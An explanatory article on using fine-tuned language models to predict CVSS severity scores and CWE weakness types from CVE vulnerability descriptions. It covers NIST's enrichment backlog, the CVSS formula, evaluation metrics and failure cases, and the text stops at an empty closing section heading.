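# Fine-tuned language models for triaging CVE vulnerability reports: accuracy, reliability and failure modes

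## What is a CVE record, and who labels it?

A CVE record is a public entry about one software vulnerability. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a programme that has assigned shared identifiers since 1999 so that vendors, scanning tools and IT departments can use the same number for the same flaw. A new record may contain little more than that number and a few sentences of description. For triage, which means deciding which vulnerabilities to examine or fix first, security teams usually also look for a severity score, a weakness type and a list of affected products. For years analysts added most of these labels by hand, a step known as enrichment. A pretrained language model can now predict the severity and weakness type from the description alone, within seconds, once it has been fine-tuned, or trained further, on records that people have already labelled.

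### One record, part by part

*CVE-2025-36553* concerns ControlVault3, the firmware of a security chip in Dell laptops. Its main parts are typical.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-36553 |
| Description | A buffer overflow in the CvManager function of ControlVault3 before version 5.15.14.19 and ControlVault3 Plus before 6.2.36.47; a crafted API call can corrupt memory |
| CVSS vector | A string that starts with CVSS:3.1/AV:L/AC:L and has a one-letter value for each of eight metrics (all eight are in the next table) |
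| Score and severity tier | 8.8, High |
| Weakness type | CWE-120 |
| Affected products | Dell's ControlVault3 and ControlVault3 Plus, Broadcom's BCM5820X chip |
| References | Dell's security advisory and a report by Talos, Cisco's threat research group |

The year in a CVE identifier is the year someone reserved the number or made the flaw public. A record can appear much later than its number suggests, so the publication date is a better basis for sorting records into "old" and "new".

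The original description is 44 words long. A model given only this text does not receive the advisory or the Talos report, where an analyst would look next.

Product names also come in a machine-readable form called CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), which lets a scanner match a record against the software on a network. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing from GCVE, a decentralised system for numbering and publishing vulnerabilities, includes a GeoVision video player. Its CPE name lists the vendor, the product, version V1.1.1.0 and the Windows platform, separated by colons.

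### The severity vector

The string of letters in the Dell record is a CVSS vector. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US-based non-profit. It has three groups of metrics. The base metrics, of which version 3.1 has eight, describe properties of the flaw that stay constant over time and across user environments. Temporal metrics can adjust the score to current circumstances, and environmental metrics can adjust it to a particular organisation, but public records and the models trained on them use almost only base metrics.

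| Base metric | Question | Possible values | Dell record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From where can the attacker strike? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Local |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does success need conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low, High | Low |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None, Low, High | Low |
| User Interaction (UI) | Must another person do something, such as open a file? | None, Required | None |
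| Scope (S) | Can the damage spread beyond the component that has the flaw? | Unchanged, Changed | Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much data can leak? | None, Low, High | High |
| Integrity (I) | How much data can the attacker alter? | None, Low, High | High |
| Availability (A) | How far can the attacker disrupt service? | None, Low, High | High |

These values allow 2,592 vectors. A fixed formula turns each vector into a score from 0 to 10, and the score determines the tier. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* lists the version 3 tiers as None for 0, Low for 0.1 to 3.9, Medium for 4.0 to 6.9, High for 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical for 9.0 to 10.0. Version 2 had no Critical tier and counted everything from 7.0 upwards as High, so "High" covers different score ranges in a training set that combines tiers from both versions.

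A change in one metric can move a record to a different severity tier. If the Dell flaw were exploitable over a network and its other metrics stayed the same, its score would rise from 8.8 to 9.9 and its tier would become Critical.

Descriptions often don't give enough information to set such a metric. *CVE-2026-2567* (2026) describes an overflow in a Wavlink network device that can be attacked remotely, which settles Attack Vector, but it doesn't give the privileges the attacker needs. The CVSS vector sets Privileges Required to High, and the score is 7.2. If Privileges Required were None, the score would be 9.8. A text-only model has to infer the missing value from similar records in its training data.

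### The weakness type

Severity is about consequences. The weakness type is about the underlying programming mistake, and it comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue in which broad types branch into narrower ones. Both the Dell and the Wavlink flaws belong to the buffer-overflow family, where a program reads or writes outside the block of memory set aside for some data:

- CWE-119: operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer, whether reads or writes
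  - CWE-787: out-of-bounds write
    - CWE-121: stack-based buffer overflow
    - CWE-122: heap-based buffer overflow
  - CWE-120: copying input to a buffer without checking its size (the "classic" overflow)

At the top of the hierarchy, GCVE's *CWE-119* covers any read or write beyond the buffer's intended boundary. *CWE-787*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), narrows this to writing past the end of the buffer or before its beginning. GCVE's *Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input ('Classic Buffer Overflow')* defines CWE-120 by a particular cause, which is copying data without first checking that it fits. CWE-787 and CWE-120 are both at the catalogue's "Base" level, so they are specific enough to be useful as labels. Both are also common, with CIRCL counting 15,631 records under CWE-787 and GCVE counting 5,742 under CWE-120.

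The two definitions overlap, since a copy that does not fit will usually write past the end of the buffer. The Dell description uses the phrase "buffer overflow" and mentions memory corruption, but it does not mention an unchecked copy. Those 44 words could reasonably be labelled CWE-119, CWE-787 or CWE-120, and the record has CWE-120. Whoever labelled the Wavlink flaw attached CWE-119, CWE-787 and CWE-121, which are three levels of a single branch, instead of choosing one. A model that answers "CWE-787" for the Dell record is wrong by the reference label, though that label describes the flaw fairly well.

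### Who writes what

A record usually begins when a researcher, a company or, increasingly, an AI system under someone's direction finds a flaw. The finder reports it and may get a credit. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-23750*, which describes a heap overflow in the Bluetooth software Golioth Pouch, credits the security firm SecMate.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), not the finder of the vulnerability, normally publishes the record. It assigns the identifier and writes the description. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data set built from every published record since 2020, the CNA is typically the vendor of the affected product or a third-party security research organisation. Many CNAs also supply a CVSS vector, a weakness type and affected versions. Their practices vary widely. The Linux project, for example, became a CNA in February 2024 and then assigned identifiers to thousands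 of bug fixes that its developers had carried over to older versions. Another project might have published few of those as vulnerabilities.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then copies the record, typically within an hour. NIST says its analysts enrich the record using the references in it and any other information public at the time. They sort the references by kind and add CVSS vectors, a weakness type and CPE names. For two decades this gave users a second opinion on the CNA's labels, in one consistent format.

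CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, added another source in 2024 with a project called Vulnrichment. ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, reported at the launch that CISA's analysts set out to fill the gap left when NIST abruptly scaled back its work earlier that year. They add CVSS scores where needed and answer three questions from a decision method called SSVC: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control. For the Dell flaw, CISA's answers are "none", "no" and "total".

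One record can therefore have labels from a CNA, NIST and CISA, and these labels can differ. In NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026), only 59.5% of the weakness types from one CNA, the security firm VulnCheck, matched NIST's own.

### Why labels are missing

NIST fell behind on enriching CVE records in early 2024 and never caught up. Submissions of new records rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period a year earlier, according to NIST (2026). NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but the backlog still grew.

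On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up the aim of enriching everything. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the three groups that now come first:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it

Every other record still appears in the NVD, but with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST gave the same status to the old backlog of unenriched records with an NVD date before 1 March 2026. Users can request enrichment by email, and NIST concedes that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE".

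A second change may matter more to anyone who trains or tests models. NIST used to score every record itself, even when the CNA had already done so, but it no longer does this routinely. Infosecurity Magazine reports an exception for scores that NIST's analysts consider out of line with the vulnerability. For most records outside the priority groups, though, NIST no longer independently checks the CNA's score.

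The volume has since grown far beyond what NIST was reacting to in April. Epoch AI counts 5,649 new records for that month and 17,223 for November. Its monthly figures for January to November 2026 total 106,057, against 47,801 for all of 2025. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that the year's total had passed 100,000. Forecasters had thought this possible but not likely. According to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), FIRST considered 70,000 to 100,000 records realistic in February and put the upper end of its 90% interval near 118,000. If December matches November, the year will end at about 123,000. At its 2025 pace, NIST would need almost five months to enrich November's records alone.

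AI systems that find flaws account for part of the surge. Epoch AI notes a large jump around 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can discover vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic also gave trusted partners access to the model, and by its own count of 22 May, Mythos Preview had helped to identify more than ten thousand bugs of High or Critical severity, not all of them public. The surge has other causes too, and it doesn't necessarily mean that software is getting worse. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that CNAs are clearing their own backlogs, developers are publishing more security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, and many open-source projects are getting sustained scrutiny for the first time.

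Far fewer new records lack a severity score than in late 2020. In Epoch AI's data, which use the CNA's score first and fill gaps from outside publishers such as CISA, 72% of records from December 2020 have no score in version 3 or later, compared with only 6% from January to November 2026. CNAs and CISA have taken over most of the scoring that the NVD used to do. Scores are missing more often from the newest records. Of the 3,291 published in the first days of December 2026, 19% had no score on 5 December, which suggests that many wait days or longer for one. These counts cover only severity, not weakness types or product names. The case for a predictive model is therefore strongest in the first days after a record is published, and later as a check on CNA scores that nobody else has reviewed.

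Two days after NIST announced its new policy, GCVE (2026) presented the policy as a reason to automate labeling and called it a structural change, not a temporary bottleneck.

NIST is moving the same way. On 12 August 2026 it published a request for information with 30 questions on how to modernise the NVD (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database* highlights the question of which tasks AI can take over and which should stay under human review. *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), from the US standards body ANSI, highlights the more basic question of whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough.

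Replies were due by 13 October. One published response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the CVE ecosystem. No NIST decision on the replies was known by early December 2026.

NIST started building AI tools for enrichment before it had the answers. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* mentions V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help enrich records and that NIST plans to release on GitHub. The programme for NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), held on 17 September, included the design of an AI agent workflow for enrichment and early results from its use at the NVD. If that workflow becomes routine, a model will produce some of the reference labels that researchers use to test their own models.

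### How to measure a model's answers

Studies of these models report a few measures, and an invented example shows how they differ. In the example, ten records have known scores, and a trained model predicts a score for each. A second program ignores the text and always predicts "Medium", with a score of 5.5.

| Record | Reference | Trained model | Always "Medium" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 Low | 4.3 Medium | 5.5 Medium |
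| 2 | 4.3 Medium | 4.3 Medium | 5.5 Medium |
| 3 | 5.3 Medium | 5.3 Medium | 5.5 Medium |
| 4 | 5.4 Medium | 7.1 High | 5.5 Medium |
| 5 | 6.1 Medium | 7.2 High | 5.5 Medium |
| 6 | 6.5 Medium | 7.5 High | 5.5 Medium |
| 7 | 7.5 High | 7.5 High | 5.5 Medium |
| 8 | 7.8 High | 8.8 High | 5.5 Medium |
| 9 | 8.8 High | 9.8 Critical | 5.5 Medium |
| 10 | 9.8 Critical | 9.8 Critical | 5.5 Medium |

Accuracy is the share of records whose predicted tier matches the reference. The trained model gets records 2, 3, 7, 8 and 10 right, so its accuracy is 50%. The constant program also reaches 50% by getting the five Medium records right, but it would never alert anyone to a serious flaw.

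Recall and precision show the difference because they are calculated separately for each tier. Recall is the share of a tier's records that the model labels correctly. The trained model correctly labels two of the three High records, a recall of 67%. Precision is the share of the model's labels for a tier that are correct. Of the model's five High labels, two are correct, a precision of 40%. For Critical, its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. The constant program has a recall of zero for both tiers.

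The F1 score combines the two measures for a single tier:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The trained model's F1 score is 0 for Low, 0.50 for Medium, 0.50 for High and 0.67 for Critical. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the tier scores, so the single Critical record counts as much as the five Medium records combined. The trained model's macro-F1 is 0.42. The constant program scores 0.67 on Medium and 0 on the other tiers, for a macro-F1 of 0.17.

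Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and reference scores. It is 0.70 points for the trained model and 1.74 for the constant program. Tier boundaries don't affect it. The predictions for records 6 and 8 are each one point too high, so they add equally to the error, although only the one for record 6 changes the tier, from Medium to High.

The constant program would do about as well on real data as in the example. In Epoch AI's counts, Medium made up 53% of the scored records from 2025, so the program would have been 53% accurate on them. The same program would have been 42% accurate on the records from January to November 2026, because the share of High records had risen from 35% to 42% and the share of Critical records from 9% to 11%.

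## How does a fine-tuned model turn a description into labels?

Pure Storage published CVE-2024-0003 in September 2024. The one-sentence description says that "a malicious user" could use "a remote administrative service" to create an account with privileged access in FlashArray Purity, the software that runs the company's storage arrays. A text-only model has to predict the severity from that sentence.

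Most models for this task are transformers, a type of neural network that relates every word in a text to the words around it. Some are encoders, which process the whole description at once and choose from a fixed list of labels. Others are generative models, the type used in chatbots, which write an answer piece by piece.

### From words to probabilities

An encoder's tokenizer first splits the description into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words usually stay whole, while rare ones break into pieces. *CVSS-BERT* (Shahid and Debar, 2021) gives the example of "xss" (cross-site scripting, a web flaw), which becomes "x" and "ss". The tokenizer also adds a special token at the start that doesn't represent a word.

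Each token then becomes a list of numbers (768 in RoBERTa-base, a widely used encoder). The list for "privileged" at first depends only on the word and its position, and the encoder's 12 layers then revise it. In each layer, a step called self-attention calculates how relevant every token in the description is to "privileged", turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions.

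The result is a contextual representation, in which the numbers for a word now reflect its neighbours. Those neighbours can change what "privileged" implies about severity. If only "a privileged user" can exploit a flaw, the attacker must already have high privileges, whereas a flaw "allowing privileged access" may give those privileges to someone who had none.

The start token goes through the same layers, and its final 768 numbers serve as a summary of the description. A small extra layer, the classification head, turns this summary into one raw score per severity tier, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the four logits into probabilities:

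probability of a tier = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all four tiers

With invented logits, the calculation looks like this:

| Tier | Logit | e^(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −1.0 | 0.37 | 1.6% |
| Medium | 1.0 | 2.72 | 12.0% |
| High | 2.0 | 7.39 | 32.6% |
| Critical | 2.5 | 12.18 | 53.8% |

The model outputs Critical, the most probable tier. Because the four probabilities always add up to 100%, it outputs a tier even when the description contains almost no information about severity.

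### What fine-tuning changes

Pretraining gives an encoder a general grasp of English. BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by filling in hidden words. The new classification head, however, starts with random weights. Fine-tuning runs labelled descriptions through the network and adjusts the weights after each small batch.

The size of each error is the cross-entropy loss:

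loss = −ln(probability of the correct tier)

If the correct tier in the example is High, the loss is −ln(0.326), or 1.12. If the model had given High a probability of 90%, the loss would be only 0.11. To reduce the loss, training raises the logit for High and lowers the other three, with the largest reduction for Critical. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight in the network contributed to the error, and training changes each weight slightly. One pass through all the training records is an epoch.

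This loss ignores the order of the tiers. If the model gives a Critical flaw a 30% probability of being Critical, the loss is the same whether the other 70% is on High or on Low. The model can learn the order only from the descriptions.

### The word-count baseline

A much simpler program can do the same job without a language model. It represents a description by its word frequencies, weighted by a scheme called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form, the weight of a word is:

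weight = occurrences in this description × ln(all descriptions / descriptions that contain the word)

Rare words get more weight than common ones. In a collection of 40,000 descriptions, a word that appears in half of them gets a weight of 0.69 per occurrence, while a word that appears in only 40 gets 6.91.

Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, built a baseline of this type from up to 50,000 single words and two-word phrases. They kept small words such as "not" and "without", which many text classifiers discard, because these can change a description's meaning. Their main classifier, logistic regression, learns how strongly each word or phrase indicates each label, then adds up the evidence and converts it into probabilities.

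The baseline's final step is much like an encoder's, but it has far less context to work with. It can tell "privileged user" from "privileged access" if both phrases are among its features, but it cannot connect words that are further apart. It also needs very little compute. Dixit and colleagues tuned and tested all their word-count models in nine minutes, and the logistic regression came within three percentage points of their fine-tuned language model on severity tiers. CVE descriptions are formulaic, so a few stock phrases help a lot in predicting the label.

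### VLAI: one classifier for the severity tier

In *VLAI*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) describe an encoder that CIRCL runs as a public service. They fine-tune RoBERTa-base for five epochs on about 550,000 descriptions and keep another 60,000 for testing. The descriptions come from CVE records, GitHub's advisories, a database of flaws in Python packages, and feeds from Red Hat, Cisco and CISA. The label is the severity tier that corresponds to the CVSS score.

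The input is the description alone, up to 512 tokens. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried adding the record's title or the CPE names of affected products, but neither helped significantly. They suggest the description already contains the key details.

CIRCL retrains the model every day:

1. Its lookup site, Vulnerability-Lookup, imports new advisories every hour.
2. Once a day, a program turns the collection into a new training set. Records that have received a score since the last run can now serve as labelled examples.
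3. Two data-centre graphics processors retrain the model in about six hours.
4. CIRCL publishes the new version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and connects it to the lookup site.

Users who look up a flaw with no CVSS score then see VLAI's estimate. A VLAI field can also appear on the page for a scored flaw, such as CVE-2024-0003, whose record includes a score from Pure Storage (GCVE, 2024).

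Daily retraining lets the model pick up new products and phrasing quickly, but it makes the model harder to test. CIRCL splits its data at random, so recent flaws end up in the training set. Dixit and colleagues left VLAI out of their comparison because its training data already included records from their test year. The 82.8% accuracy that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report comes from a random split.

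VLAI predicts only a severity tier. For a description with the phrase "execute arbitrary code", it gave Critical a probability of 98%. An analyst who disagrees can't tell whether that rating was based on the attacker needing no password or on no other user having to click anything. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy list predicting the full CVSS vector as a possible next step.

### CVSS-BERT: one classifier per metric

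In 2021 Shahid and Debar trained eight encoders, one for each base metric. Each encoder predicts the most probable value for its metric, and a program joins the eight values into a full vector and calculates the score from it.

They used BERT-small, which has four layers instead of standard BERT's 12. For the first three epochs they trained only the classification heads, because a new head makes large errors and the resulting corrections could overwrite what the encoder learned in pretraining. They then trained the heads and encoders together for three more epochs.

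Accuracy ranged from 83.8% for Privileges Required to 96.1% for Attack Complexity, though 93% of the records had the same Attack Complexity value. Shahid and Debar split records from 2018 to 2020 at random, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

Their analysis of individual words is still useful. For each prediction, they measured how sensitive the winning logit was to small changes in each token's numbers. They then listed the tokens that most often had a strong influence. For Privileges Required, these included:

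| Predicted value | Influential words and phrases |
|---|---|
| None | "unauthenticated", "remote", "remote attacker" |
| Low | "authenticated", "local users", "low privileged" |
| High | "admin", "administrator", "high privileged" |

Most of these words describe privileges, but "remote" describes the attacker's location. The classifier probably learned to use it because many flaws that remote attackers can exploit also require no login. This shortcut works on most records but fails when a remote attacker needs an administrator's password.

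The eight encoders also work independently, so their answers can form a combination that analysts rarely use. In a NIST study of the CVSS formula, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) report that 66 of the 2,592 possible combinations, or vectors, cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD.

### Phi-3.5: a model that writes out the labels

A generative model can take its earlier answers into account. Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that anyone can download. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, writes the most probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its answer is a JSON object, a structured text with named fields. For CVE-2024-0003 the content was:

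```
attack_vector:        NETWORK
attack_complexity:    LOW
privileges_required:  NONE
user_interaction:     NONE
scope:                UNCHANGED
confidentiality:      HIGH
integrity:            HIGH
availability:         HIGH
cwe:                  CWE-287
cvss_score:           9.8
severity:             CRITICAL
```

The eight metrics come before the score because everything the model has written becomes part of its input, so it can use the whole vector when it writes the score. After fine-tuning, the score it wrote matched the vector it wrote in 99.8% of answers.

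The training examples, and not just the order of the fields, make the score match the vector. Without fine-tuning, Phi-3.5-mini's score matched its vector in only 3.4% of answers, even though its prompt had the fields in the same order. The fine-tuned model may not be doing any arithmetic, since a few dozen vectors account for most records and it could have learned the score for each.

Dixit and colleagues trained the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way to fine-tune a large model without changing its original weights. Those weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

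adapted matrix = W + s × B × A

A typical matrix in Phi-3.5-mini has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million numbers. B has 3,072 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 3,072 columns. Training changes only the 98,304 numbers in B and A, about 1% as many as in the full matrix. The shared dimension, 16, is the rank. A low rank limits how much the addition can change the model's behaviour, but a narrow task like this one needs only a limited change. The factor s is a fixed setting that controls the strength of the addition.

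Fine-tuning applied LoRA to the last 16 layers, which gave 12.6 million trainable parameters, or 0.33% of the model. One epoch on about 40,000 records from 2022 and 2023 took 2.5 hours on an Apple M5 Pro, a laptop-class chip. Accuracy on held-back records was still rising at the end, so longer training might have improved it. The fine-tuned model processes a record in about half a second.

The three designs compare as follows:

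| | VLAI | CVSS-BERT | Fine-tuned Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | One encoder | Eight small encoders | Generative model |
| Output | Severity tier | CVSS vector | CVSS vector, CWE, score and tier |
| Source of the score | No score | Formula | Written by the model, or formula |
| Training records | About 550,000, updated daily | 22,963 from 2018–2020 | About 40,000 from 2022–2023 |
| Maximum input | 512 tokens | 128 tokens | 2,000 characters |

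### How the formula turns a vector into a score

Formula scoring means predicting the vector first and calculating the score and tier from it. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives separate versions for unchanged and changed scope. For unchanged scope, the calculation has four steps:

1. Combined impact = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
2. Impact = 6.42 × combined impact
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
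4. Score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, so is the score. Each letter code stands for a number that depends on the metric's value:

| Metric | Numbers for unchanged scope |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
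| User Interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

In the NVD's vector for CVE-2024-0003, all three impacts are High. The combined impact is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915, and the impact is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87. The fine-tuned model predicted the same three values, so the impact computed from its predictions is also 5.87.

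The two vectors differ only in Privileges Required. With the model's value, None, the rest of the calculation is:

- exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, rounded up to **9.8, Critical**

With the NVD's value, High, it is:

- exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 1.23
- score = 5.87 + 1.23 = 7.10 (7.108 before rounding the parts), rounded up to **7.2, High**

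For CVE-2024-0008, a flaw in firewall software from Palo Alto Networks, the model predicted the same vector and the same 9.8. Here the NVD agrees that the attacker needs no privileges, but it sets User Interaction to Required:

- exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84
- score = 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, rounded up to **8.8, High**

The constants look arbitrary, and the CVSS specification doesn't explain them. According to Mell and colleagues, members of the CVSS working group rated the severity of a set of real vulnerabilities by hand, and mathematicians then fitted an equation to those ratings. Mell and colleagues compared the formula with the judgement of 12 experts from the group. Its scores differed from the closest consistent set of expert rankings by 0.13 points on average.

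The formula itself adds little error. Dixit and colleagues wrote their own calculator and reproduced the NVD's score for all 86,870 records in their data. When a score calculated from predicted metrics differs from the NVD's, at least one of those metrics must differ too. An analyst can look for that metric, correct it and recalculate, which isn't possible when the model predicts only a severity tier.

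Formula scoring also changes which errors a model makes. Dixit and colleagues compared it with direct prediction of the tier, using the same word-count features and logistic regression:

| | Direct prediction | Formula scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Recall for Critical | 50.7% | 73.3% |
| Precision for Critical | 52.1% | 45.4% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.479 | 0.516 |

Accuracy stayed the same, but the program found many more of the Critical flaws and raised more false alarms. Formula scoring reduced the accuracy of another classifier, a random forest, from 66.9% to 64.0% because it predicted the individual metrics less well. It made almost no difference for the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 because the scores the model wrote already followed the formula.

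The way the metrics combine probably explains the extra Critical predictions. In the 2024 test records, the most common values are network attack vector, low attack complexity, no privileges, no user interaction, unchanged scope and high for all three impacts. Together these values produce a score of 9.8, but only 10.5% of the records have that score. A model that uses the most common value whenever a description lacks a detail will therefore predict 9.8 too often.

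### Why the model chose wrongly

In the CVE-2024-0003 description, "administrative" suggests that the attacker already has an administrator's rights, and Dixit and colleagues think NIST's analysts read it that way. They think "a malicious user" led the model to assume an outsider. That is plausible, but they did not measure how individual words influenced Phi-3.5. "Remote" may also have contributed, since it was linked with None in CVSS-BERT.

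The word-count models disagreed on Privileges Required for the same sentence. Logistic regression and the random forest predicted Low, while a version of logistic regression that gives rare values more weight in training predicted High, which matches the NVD.

Pure Storage published similar sentences about other flaws in the same product, and they show how little the wording settles:

| Record | Wording | NVD: privileges | Model: privileges |
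|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0002 | "an attacker can employ a privileged account" | None | High |
| CVE-2024-0003 | "a malicious user could use a remote administrative service" | High | None |
| CVE-2024-0004 | "an user with array admin role" | High | High |

The model was right about CVE-2024-0004, where the description gives the attacker's role. Its mistake on CVE-2024-0002 was the opposite of its mistake on CVE-2024-0003. A human reader could easily have made the same mistake on CVE-2024-0002, because the description doesn't explain why someone who uses a privileged account needs no privileges.

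Pure Storage, the vendor, scores CVE-2024-0003 at 9.1, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0003* (2024). It agrees with the NVD that the attacker needs high privileges, but it sets Scope to Changed. The model's tier, Critical, therefore matches the vendor's but not the NVD's, although its vector matches neither.

All four trained systems in the study by Dixit and colleagues mislabelled User Interaction for CVE-2024-0008. According to the description, web sessions in a management interface "do not expire in certain situations", which allows unauthorised access. It mentions no second person, so the models predicted None, the value in 66% of the test records. NIST chose Required, possibly because an administrator has to log in and leave a session open before anyone can misuse it. The description omits this step, so a model would have to infer it from how web sessions work.

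### What a text-only model never sees

The missing information about CVE-2024-0008 was in the vendor's advisory, which NIST's record links to. The advisory, Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2024-0008*, gives the attack vector as Physical. The workaround in the record at GCVE (2024) is to make computers with access to the interface lock their screens when idle. The vendor evidently had in mind someone who sits down at an administrator's unattended computer, not an attacker on the internet.

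Wiz's *CVE-2024-0008* gives the vendor's CVSS 3.1 score as 6.6, Medium. Changing Attack Vector from Network to Physical in the NVD's vector produces exactly 6.6, so this one metric could explain the whole difference between the NVD and the vendor. The model labels the flaw Critical, while the NVD rates it High and the vendor rates it Medium. A model could not infer physical access from this description, however many others it was trained on.

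Access to the links wouldn't always help. The only reference in NVD's *CVE-2024-0003* (2024) is the address of Pure Storage's general security page.

A description also lacks the source code and contains only what its author chose to mention. With the code, an analyst could check whether the administrative service asks for a password before it creates an account, which would show whether an attacker needs privileges to exploit CVE-2024-0003.

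The model also has no information about the network where the software runs. The reference labels don't reflect it either, because base metrics are the same for every user. A firewall vulnerability gets the same base score whether the management interface is open to the internet or administrators can reach it only from a locked room.

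## How accurate are severity predictions, and which way do they err?

VLAI, CIRCL's severity classifier, reached 82.8% accuracy on a random test split. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also ran it on recent records that had no CVSS score yet. About 85% of those predictions matched the severity tier of the score that vendors or the NVD later published.

The second test is closer to real use, because nobody had scored the flaws when the model labelled them. However, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy don't give the number of records, their dates or the selection method. The 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points with 100 records and about 2 with 1,000.

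Many users now get VLAI's labels without having tested the model themselves. In April 2026, GCVE quoted an accuracy of 82.89% when it offered the model as a first-pass estimate for records that NIST no longer scores. By May, GCVE (2026) was also publishing the labels in bulk, each tagged as machine-generated and unreviewed. Similar models have been less accurate, at 67% to 70%, on records newer than their training data.

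### How a random split leaks answers

CVE descriptions repeat each other, and Talibzade, Drago and Bergadano (2025) call them heavily schematic. For example, CVE-2024-0207 and CVE-2024-0208 both describe a "dissector crash" in Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic. The two descriptions give the same consequence and the same two ways to trigger it, and differ only in the network protocol and the affected versions.

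If a random split puts one Wireshark record in the training set and the other in the test set, the model has trained on almost the same sentence with its correct label and can reproduce that label from memory. In the time-ordered test by Dixit and colleagues, neither record was in the training data, and three of the four trained systems wrongly predicted for both records that the attack needs another person's help.

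VLAI's split puts about 90% of records in the training set. If a test record has one near-duplicate in the collection, there is therefore about a 90% chance that the near-duplicate is in the training data. With two near-duplicates, the chance that at least one is there rises to about 99%.

The twin may describe the same flaw, because *VulnTrain*, the CIRCL code that builds the data set, combines several sources. A flaw in a Python package could appear as a CVE record, a GitHub advisory and an entry in the Python package database. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy do not describe any step that keeps such copies on the same side of the split.

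A random split also mixes records from different years, so a model can train on records published after the ones it is tested on. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of models that detect flaws in source code, calls this "time travel" and recommends splitting data chronologically.

One of CIRCL's training logs is consistent with this, though it doesn't prove it. The log is for *vulnerability-severity-classification-roberta-base-expC*, an experimental version that trained for eight epochs instead of five. Its accuracy on the evaluation set rose from 73.6% after the first epoch to 84.8% after the last. The loss on the same records fell until the sixth epoch and then rose from 0.486 to 0.507, while the training loss ended at 0.17. The model got more records right but became more confidently wrong about some of the others. This often happens when a model starts to memorise its training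 set, which helps it much more with near-copies of those records than with new text.

A temporal split prevents most of this leakage, but it can be too strict for a model like VLAI, which is retrained daily and may already have learned from similar flaws scored the week before. A test with a long gap between training and test records removes that advantage, which the model would have in real use. A random split is too lenient, because it can train the model on one record's score and test it on a near-identical record published at the same time. In real use, neither record would have a score yet. VLAI's accuracy on new records is probably below 82.8% and above that of a model a year out of date, but no published test shows where in that range it falls.

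### Results on later records

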